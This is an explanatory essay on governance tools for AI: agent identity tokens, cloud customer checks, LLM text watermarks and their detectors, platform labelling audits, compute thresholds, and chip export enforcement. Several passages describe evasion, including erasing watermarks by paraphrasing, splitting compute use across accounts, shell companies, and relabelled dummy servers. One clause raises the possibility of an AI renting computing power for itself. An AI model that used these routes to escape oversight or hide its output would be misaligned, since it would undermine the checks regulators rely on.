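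*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and co-authors, ties an agent to its user by extending the standards behind buttons such as "log in with Google". The user's login provider issues a signed token that identifies the user, and another token describes the agent. A delegation token links the two and lists what the agent may do. A website can check these tokens before it lets the agent act, and such permissions can expire or be withdrawn.

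The design lets investigators trace an action to an account. But many login providers know only that the same customer has come back, so investigators may find only an email address. Even when they can identify a person, a record that she let an agent spend £500 is evidence about liability but doesn't establish whether she, the agent's developer or the shop bears the loss.

Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler and co-authors defined in a 2024 paper, let people show online services that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one, and should build in ways to limit theft and transfer. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and services can't link the pseudonyms even if they collude with the issuer. A service can enforce a ban on someone who breaks its rules, because that person can't simply get another credential from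 the same issuer. Holders are accountable only within each service, since the design deliberately prevents anyone from using the credential to trace them for a lawsuit.

The hard part of the scheme is that issuers must be able to tell whether they have seen a person before. Adler and co-authors suggested governments or other trusted institutions as issuers, and preferred to have several. Having several loosens the limit on accounts per person, because a service that accepts five issuers lets each person open five accounts. An operator would then need 2,000 willing people to open 10,000 fake accounts, which is still far harder than opening them without the scheme.

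Companies deployed agents before the tools for identifying who was behind them were ready. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. The first specification explicitly left authentication and authorisation out of its core. A revision in March 2025 added an authorisation method based on existing login standards, but made it optional. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced the next month, lets an agent list the kinds of credential it accepts, but the other side has to obtain one outside the protocol. In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Such a project could put an organisation in charge of the technical standards, but somebody would still have to vouch for the people behind the agents.

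### Customer checks in the cloud

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted cloud companies to confirm that anyone renting large amounts of computing power was a legitimate legal entity, partly in case an AI system tried to rent some for itself. Their main concern was human customers, including foreign armed forces that couldn't buy restricted chips but could use them remotely.

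The proposed checks come from banking. A cloud provider would examine customers whose total use was approaching a threshold, initially about the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4. It would collect registration documents, the names of directors, and details of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider could measure use without looking at customers' data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing.

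In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners (law firm Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2024).

Both plans depend on finding out who really owns a company. Egan and Heim expected this information to be easy to get, since customers would already have it on hand for their banks. But they also reported that shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide their owners, had caused trouble for the US Treasury's financial crime unit. This was despite the estimated $40.7 billion that US financial institutions spent on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim pointed to a new Treasury rule requiring companies registered in the US to report who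 controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US. A cloud provider can still ask these companies who owns them, but it has less to check their answers against.

Customers can also stay below a threshold by splitting their use between accounts, as bank customers used to break up large cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. If the threshold for computing is 100 units and a project needs 300, four accounts using 75 each will stay under it. A single provider might notice that the four accounts belong together, but four providers with one account each probably wouldn't. Egan and Heim warned that antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing the information that would reveal the connection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise considers the checks straightforward for a single provider but difficult to coordinate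 between several.

Egan and Heim weren't offloading the hard problems, since they discussed both kinds of evasion, asked the government for guidance on antitrust law, wanted the Commerce Department to run the scheme, and said the scheme was imperfect.

The 2024 rule stalled. One of the two executive orders behind it was revoked in January 2025, and a copy of the AI policy database AGORA from that March still lists the rule as proposed, in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The government turned to export controls instead, but BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, according to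 *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Three days later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced customer checks by another route, making "rigorous" checks by the recipient a condition for certain exports of AI chips. Applicants must also list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them.

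A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, which prevents some customers from avoiding the limit by splitting their use. But a customer who rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators would still seem to stay below it.

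Export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. But if a shell company hides its parent well enough to raise no suspicion, the exporter has no knowledge of the parent and needs no licence. The rule therefore requires exporters to act on what they learn about ownership, but makes no one responsible for uncovering what a careful customer conceals.

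It does better on accountability. A Chinese company may be out of reach of American courts, but the operator of the data centre that serves it usually wants more American chips. Operators already providing significant computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

BIS (2026) described the rule in its announcement as designed to ensure that restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through data centres in third countries. This is possible only for customers whose ownership is visible. The announcement omits that condition, even though hidden ownership is an old problem that banks have spent heavily on without solving. BIS is offloading the problem, though this is a mild case because "designed to" describes an aim.

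### When leaving identity open is reasonable

People who leave identity out of a standard often defend the choice by saying that it protects anonymity and lets several systems compete. This defense is strong when the people involved either want to be known or can stay anonymous without defeating the standard's purpose. C2PA, for example, could safely let newspapers and photographers choose whether to identify themselves. A newspaper benefits from proving that a picture is its own, so it will make the effort to get a credential. A photographer in danger can go without one, and the record of how her camera made the picture will be just as accurate.

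Optional identification fails when a check is meant to catch people who gain from hiding, because only honest cloud customers and agent operators will identify themselves. Optional authentication may be fine for an agent that reads files on its owner's computer. If an agent takes payments from strangers, someone has to decide to turn away anyone unidentified, and a protocol that leaves authentication optional needs to specify who makes that decision.

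Protecting anonymity doesn't always require leaving identity out of a standard. The Creator Assertions Working Group gives the example of a human rights worker who films violence at a protest and attaches her identity to the footage. An organisation she trusts checks the footage, then removes her name before publishing it. Personhood credentials also build anonymity into the design. Both approaches give somebody the task of protecting the person, which omitting identity does not.

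A government that is the only issuer of credentials can shut a dissident out of every service by refusing her one. Competition among issuers reduces this risk, but it also lets an impostor look for the most careless issuer. If a service accepts ten issuers and an impostor has an independent 5% chance of fooling each, the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Services can limit the damage by showing who vouched for a name and on what evidence, so that readers can tell a name backed by a checked passport from one backed by a social media account.

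## Watermarks that others must add, detect and show

A watermark can show only that a particular company's AI probably produced some text, images or audio; it doesn't identify anybody. Because the watermark is part of the content, it can survive copying that strips a signed provenance record from a file. But people learn something from it only if the AI's developer added it, somebody with the right detector looked for it, and the app that carried the content displayed the result. Different organisations usually do these jobs.

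### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in these picks. If we treat tokens as whole words, the version with a secret key works like this:

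1. The program combines the key with the previous word and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The random numbers mark a share γ of the vocabulary as favoured. A different previous word gives a different list of favoured words.
3. The program makes the favoured words more likely, then picks the next word as usual.

In one of the paper's main tests, the third step multiplied the weight of each favoured word by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, the model then picks the favoured one 88% of the time. But if a word that isn't favoured starts with a probability of 99.9%, its probability falls only to about 99.3%, so the model still writes "Obama" after "Barack".

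The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the list of favoured words at each position and counts how many of the text's words are on it. Somebody writing without the key would use favoured words about γ of the time, just by chance. If g of the T words are favoured, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance predicts. Take a text of 200 words with γ = 0.5, of which 140 are favoured. Chance predicts 100, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, and z is about 5.7. According to the formula, unmarked text would score that high about eight times in a billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which unmarked text should pass three times in 100,000. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of marked texts 200 tokens long.

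A score of 5.7 is therefore strong evidence that a program using this key chose many of the words. It doesn't indicate who asked for the text, whether the text is true, or whether a model wrote it or heavily edited it.

A low score proves much less, because a person or another company's model with a different key may have written the text. A watermarked text may also score low if it is short, because z grows only with the square root of the length. If 70% of the words are favoured, z is 5.7 for 200 words but 2.8 for 50. Predictable text may score low too. Most of the watermarked texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect left the model little choice of words, typically because it was repeating something it had memorised.

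The formula also makes false alarms look rarer than they are. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) compared the scores of 4,000 unmarked texts with the bell curve that the formula assumes and found small but clear differences. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the approximation is unsuitable for detection because it will wrongly flag human writing. Even if the rate were exactly three in 100,000, schools that checked ten million honest essays would accuse about 300 innocent pupils. If they ran detectors from 100 companies on every essay, and each detector had its own key and the same error rate, they would accuse about 30,000.

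Google DeepMind published a related method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. It uses the key to generate the random numbers that settle close choices between words, so it needn't push the model towards words it would otherwise have avoided. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude models now use a version of this method and describes how Google tested the original. Google served a watermarked model to some users of its Gemini chatbot, compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unmarked model, and found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that watermarking makes responses little worse for users, but the test didn't measure how often anyone detects the watermark.

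### Who may run the detector

Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted that a developer could publish the detector or keep it private and answer queries. If the detector is private, readers depend on the developer to run the check and report the result honestly. Forgers can use a public detector to learn whether they have removed a mark, or to make someone else's work appear AI-made. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone opens a detector to the public.

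Companies have so far been more open with pictures than with text. Google promotes Gemini's ability to recognise pictures from its own image generator. When NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested Gemini on five of these pictures with the visible watermark removed, it identified them all. It did much worse on videos from OpenAI's Sora. According to Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, Google and OpenAI have since both adopted SynthID for images. This should make it easier to check one company's pictures with another's tools if they share detectors.

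Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a text detector in "private preview". Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, civil society groups and some businesses can apply to use it. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) pointed out that in November 2026 most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's mark. A school may be able to run a check on a pupil's essay that the pupil can't repeat.

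Limiting the detector to experts makes some sense, because text detectors are less reliable than image detectors and a worried parent or an angry former colleague may not know what a z-score of 3 means. But the detector's owner must then decide who counts as an expert, and most readers can't see the watermark or check for it.

### Generators that add no mark

The 2023 scheme was for "proprietary language models", meaning models that a company runs on its own computers. The company controls how its program picks words, so it can ensure that the text is watermarked. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the people who run it control how words are picked and can leave the watermark out. Developers also can't recall existing copies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues stated this limit in their abstract and claimed only that watermarks could mitigate harm, so it was fair to exclude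 downloadable models.

Light editing is unlikely to hide a watermark in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that, in a strict version of their scheme that never uses an unfavoured word, an attacker who had full knowledge of the lists and changed 200 words in 1,000 would still leave z at about 6.3. Thorough rewriting is more of a threat. Young and colleagues say that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing, and they cite *Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and co-authors. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the attacker, any watermark can be erased from generated content without noticeably damaging the content. Watermarks can still be useful, because most people who copy text from a chatbot aren't trying to erase anything, but better engineering alone is unlikely to stop someone determined to remove them.

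### Whether platforms showed the label

Even a perfect mark doesn't help someone scrolling through a feed unless the platform displays it. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it carried a signed record disclosing its origin, and posted it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to click to see. All eight platforms stripped out the record. OpenAI had also hidden a watermark in its videos, but it kept the detector for internal use, so outsiders couldn't use the watermark to check the video.

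The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a larger test. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with TikTok's own tools.

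Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved:

| Platform | Share of AI-made uploads labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

These audits mostly tested whether platforms read the data attached to files, not whether they could detect hidden watermarks. They also used only a few large companies' tools and weren't meant to represent everything people post. But the uploads should have been easy cases, since they came from companies that had promised to mark their output and went to platforms that had promised to label it. Someone trying to deceive people would presumably avoid being labeled more often.

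Some of the failures had mundane causes. IPTC, the news-technology body, explained that Meta's AI put a standard label in a part of its image files that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't read. Pinterest read the signed records from OpenAI but not those from Google, although both companies used the same standard. Moving a file between apps in the ordinary way can also remove the data.

Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and Pinterest had all said they would use the records to label AI content, although Meta and Pinterest hadn't promised this for video. A company that relied on those promises wasn't offloading the display problem, at least for images, even though the platforms then did the job badly. But AI companies had made a much broader promise. According to The Washington Post, Google, OpenAI and others had committed to developing systems to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated".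 That promise was offloading, because no system of marks can ensure this while people can use generators that add none, and nobody had taken responsibility for those generators.

Platforms have recently moved some of the work to the people who post. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI content that its creators hadn't labelled (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). A creator can restore a post's reach by labelling it or asking for a review. This gives honest creators a good reason to disclose, but Meta still has to detect AI content from those who don't. X was only testing automatic labels in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

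### What the law assigned, and to whom

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. It began on 2 December for systems already on the market, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

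The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the law binds companies either way. Signatories must normally mark images, audio and video with both a signed record and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs none. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

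The code covers detection quite thoroughly. Signatories must provide a free detector and open it to the general public if the public may see the content. However, companies may limit text detectors to verified experts until the methods become more reliable. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed copy of the result, which could help in a dispute.

The code is much weaker on unmarked models. The first draft expected model developers to build marking into their models, according to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, but the final version only encourages it. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) had asked for stronger requirements on openly released models. The code forbids users of most signatories' systems to remove marks from a file's data, but developers of open-source systems need only mention in their documentation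 that users shouldn't. As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list, though they must still obey the Act if they serve the EU market.

The code's provisions on display only encourage signatories that run a platform or search engine to preserve the marks. Its drafters explicitly excluded what happens downstream, writing that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed".

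Article 50(5) requires companies to give people the information clearly "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For providers, the code interprets this as a duty to show clear results to people who see the content and want to verify where it came from. Someone who suspects nothing won't check, so they won't get the information. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that companies are complying only nominally, through detectors that most people can't reach. She is right about text. For deepfakes, a separate rule requires whoever uses the AI to disclose them, but people who publish deepfakes to deceive are the least likely to obey it. In those cases the law is meant to ensure that viewers know, but Article 50 doesn't make any platform responsible for telling them.

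California gave platforms that responsibility. Its AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free public detector. An amendment signed in October 2025 adds two duties from 1 January 2027, both of which the EU's code only encourages. Large platforms must look for standard provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly strip it out. Websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that omit the disclosures. The platform rule probably won't help with a company's secret watermark, because it concerns data in widely adopted formats.

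### Is it useful to mark only most of it?

Goedecke argues that signing only AI-made images is pointless, because anyone who wants to pass one off as a photograph can remove the signature. Almost no real photographs carry one either, so viewers can't conclude anything from its absence. He thinks signing could work well once cameras and phones do it by default, since most users won't be sophisticated enough to attack it.

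But his point about unsophisticated users also supports marking AI content now. Suppose a social network carries 300 AI-made pictures. Companies that add marks made 80% of them, 90% of the marks survive, and the platform labels 67% of the pictures whose marks survive, as the best performers in Indicator's second audit did. The platform then correctly labels about 145 of the 300, which is less than half but up from none. Research cited by The Washington Post found that such labels do make people aware that content is fake.

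The other 155 AI-made pictures are among the 855 without a label, so a viewer who picks an unlabelled picture has an 18% chance of getting an AI-made one, down from 30% when nothing had labels. If every mark survived and the platform displayed them all, the chance would fall to about 8%, and the remaining AI-made pictures would all come from generators that don't add marks. Labels help viewers as long as they remember the 18% chance. If they start to treat every unlabelled picture as genuine, the labels help forgers, because forgers' pictures are disproportionately among the 155.

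How much this matters depends on what people use the marks for. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted, among other things, to help developers keep AI-written text out of the training data for new models. A developer who catches half of that text has cleaner data and loses little by missing the rest. A newspaper that receives a picture the night before an election gets almost no help from the absence of a mark and still has to find out who took it.

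## Checking and enforcing limits on computing power

Governments that want to control AI often start with hardware because chips, unlike downloadable models, can't easily be copied. Ansari adds that large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, that governments can deny people access to chips, and that anyone with the right records can count the operations used in a training run.

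A rule on computing power needs a threshold at which it applies, a way to check how much computing somebody used, and a penalty for breaking it. A legislator can write the threshold in one line, but checking use and enforcing penalties require instruments, inspectors and money.

### Thresholds and self-reported figures

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's wider risks and report serious incidents.

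One way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually achieved, and the time they ran. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 29 days, or about 2.5 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,500,000 = 10²⁵

If the developer reports 30% instead of 40%, the total falls to 7.5 × 10²⁴ and the presumption no longer applies. An outsider who counted the chips and the days would know only that the total was at most 2.5 × 10²⁵.

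The United States also set thresholds in an October 2023 executive order. Developers had to report training runs above a certain size, and operators had to report any cluster of chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast enough connections between them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the EU's threshold in about 28 hours. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a reporting system, though nobody tested how well it would work against people trying to evade it.

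Treaty proposals are more ambitious. Ansari describes one, a "Global Compute Pause Button", that would combine caps on operations with registries of chips and licences that chips need to run. Others would create an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Ansari finds that all these proposals depend on technology that doesn't yet exist at the standard a government would need.

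| Rule | Threshold | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Developers' own figures | Fines |
| US order, 2023–2025 | Size of training run or cluster | Reports from developers and operators | Left to existing law |
| Treaty proposals | Caps of various kinds | Mostly hardware still to be developed | Varies, and may include chips that stop at the cap |

According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical way to confirm how much computing a developer reports using, or to detect an unreported training run. A developer can also stay below a threshold by splitting the work, or by training a small model on a larger one's answers. The thresholds also go out of date. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading models doubles about every six months, which would multiply it by ten in 20 months. The EU can raise its threshold,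 but the EU's AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

Self-reported figures still have some value, because a large company that lied about a training run would risk a fine and depend on many employees staying silent. Income tax also starts from what people declare, but a tax office can compare a return with records from banks and employers. The nearest equivalent for AI is a cloud company's billing records, which don't cover developers that own their data centres.

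### What the hardware can do so far

Ansari complains that most writing on compute governance comes from policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists, who mention "on-chip metering" or "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them. To correct this, Ansari collected 20 mechanisms from the literature, divided them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale:

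- **Currently deployable:** working prototypes or products exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is technically plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** there is no clear way to build it.

The ratings come from published documents rather than tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

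Billing records can be used now, and so can programs that recognise AI training from a data centre's use of power, chips and network connections, as long as the customer isn't trying to fool them. These programs were 95% accurate in one set of tests. If that rate applied equally to all jobs, and 100 jobs in 1,000 were AI training, a program would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 45. Nobody has systematically tested the programs on customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters are also available, but they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation on their own, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

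A meter inside the chip would be much more informative. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but they were built for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. One proposed replacement would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would add up to only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

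Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. They include on-chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. The delay in developing them matters because these plans rely on only a few companies being able to make the most advanced chips. Ansari expects that advantage to shrink over roughly the time the mechanisms take to mature.

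Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This standard is more realistic, but it moves some of the difficulty from engineers to governments, because traces of tampering are only useful if an inspector sees them and somebody is willing to act.

### Two designs for checking

Some researchers study how limits could be verified instead of assuming that they can be. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early example, proposes that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep records of the training run that should let an inspector confirm that the run would have produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up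 a large secret stock.

The scheme works only if training that breaks the rules requires large numbers of specialised chips, because Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices. Governments must also be able to track the chips from the factory, and owners must be unable to disable the snapshots. Inspectors need a reliable way to tell a genuine training record from a fabricated one, which Shavit presented as an unsolved technical problem. The scheme does not address what the rules should be.

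Baker and colleagues cover more ground, with the help of 18 expert interviews. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, but assume that a state may be determined to cheat. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the state said it was, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification:

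| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work | The chip's supplier may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use, for example, with declared work | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
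| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Participants may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and say that each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. But the three that rely on people seem likely to fail together. Suppose everyone who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does is over 99% with 500 people, but 18% with 20. A state that keeps the group small and loyal therefore weakens whistleblowing, interviews and much of its rivals' spying at once. The taps and the sensors also share a weakness, since both need computers that the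 two sides trust to analyse the data.

The paper's abstract says that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". According to its summary, states will probably be able to get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Baker and colleagues also leave open which technical rules would make AI safer. A model could be dangerous even if inspectors proved that it took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, or that it scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. A treaty can't achieve its purpose unless this problem is solved, and it may be harder than verification. But the exclusion is fair, because Baker and colleagues promise only a way to check compliance with whatever rules states agree on, and they say in their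 summary that choosing effective rules needs separate work. A politician who presented a verified limit on operations as proof that AI was safe would be offloading the problem.

### The bureau behind the chip controls

American export controls are the best test so far of what happens after a government sets a limit on hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that also proposed the customer checks for cloud companies, issues export licences and investigates breaches.

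The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for this job. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, and that it had no long-term workforce plan. For fiscal 2026, the bureau requested $303 million and 830 positions (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) and received $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). For 2027, it has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents (*BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026).

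Chip smuggling is a large business. A Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At least eight Chinese networks have each done deals worth more than $100 million, according to reports cited in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

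In a March 2026 letter to Lutnick (Senator Cotton's office, 2026), Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga listed further cases. Investigators were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported over $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Prosecutors had charged employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars to China. According to the letter, the smugglers used hair dryers to remove labels from real servers, then stuck the labels on dummy servers to fool auditors. The letter also quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who said that the bureau caught significant smuggling but feared it was "just the tip of the iceberg".

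Finding more smugglers deters them only if the bureau acts on what it finds. If G is the gain from a shipment, F the penalty, d the chance of detection and r the chance that detection leads to punishment, then smuggling pays, on average, whenever

G > d × r × F

If smuggling a shipment brings a gain of $20 million and the penalty is $100 million, smuggling stops being profitable on average only once 20% of shipments are detected and punished. If the bureau detects half of all shipments but punishes only 30% of those it detects, it punishes 15% of the total. Raising detection to 60% brings that to 18%, which still isn't enough. Raising the punishment rate to 50% instead brings it to 25%, which is enough.

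A whistleblower bill that the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026 would mainly increase detection. Informants could receive 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, and the bureau would have to open a formal investigation of every credible report within 60 days. Senator Warner's office says the bill provides no new money, though fines could pay for running the programme as well as the rewards. The bureau's caseload would therefore grow before it had more investigators.

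### The Chip Security Act

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced it in the House. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

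The Commerce Department could choose inspections, attestations, location signals or any other mechanism it found convincing, but each of the first three leaves a problem unsolved.

Inspectors can visit the data centre that is supposed to have the chips. The bill calls for "periodic" visits, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the dummy servers support the point. Inspectors would also have to check the chips themselves rather than their labels.

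An attestation is a statement, usually from an American company or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for. The company must also show that it has kept secure control of them. Attestation could work well for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it is much weaker when a shell company is involved. Singapore has charged three people with falsifying paperwork about where chips were going.

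Location signals are the most technical option. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

300 × t / 2 kilometres away

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres. It can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,550 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

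*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that smugglers could defeat location checks with proxies or artificial delays. This is a strong objection to methods that trust an internet address, but a weak one to methods that time a chip's reply. Delay can make a chip look farther away but never nearer, and a proxy in Kuala Lumpur that had to fetch the answer from Guangzhou would only add delay. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

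CSIS is more convincing when it argues that a chip can fail to reply for innocent reasons. Some data centres have no outside internet connection, and large operators seldom run all their chips at once. A fast reply can confirm a chip's location, but a slow or missing one proves nothing, so somebody has to investigate. If a million chips were abroad and 1% failed to confirm their location, there would be 10,000 to investigate. Exporters could resolve many of these cases, and missing chips would often belong to the same shipment. Still, CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate of the March text, projects that the bureau would need only ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It lists their work as writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports.

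The signals themselves would be cheap. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy of under $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers would therefore cost at most about $12.5 million a year, a small fraction of the value of one large smuggling deal. The network doesn't exist yet, although a demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers. The bill calls for a "trusted landmark server" but doesn't specify who would run it.

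### Whether the technology is ready

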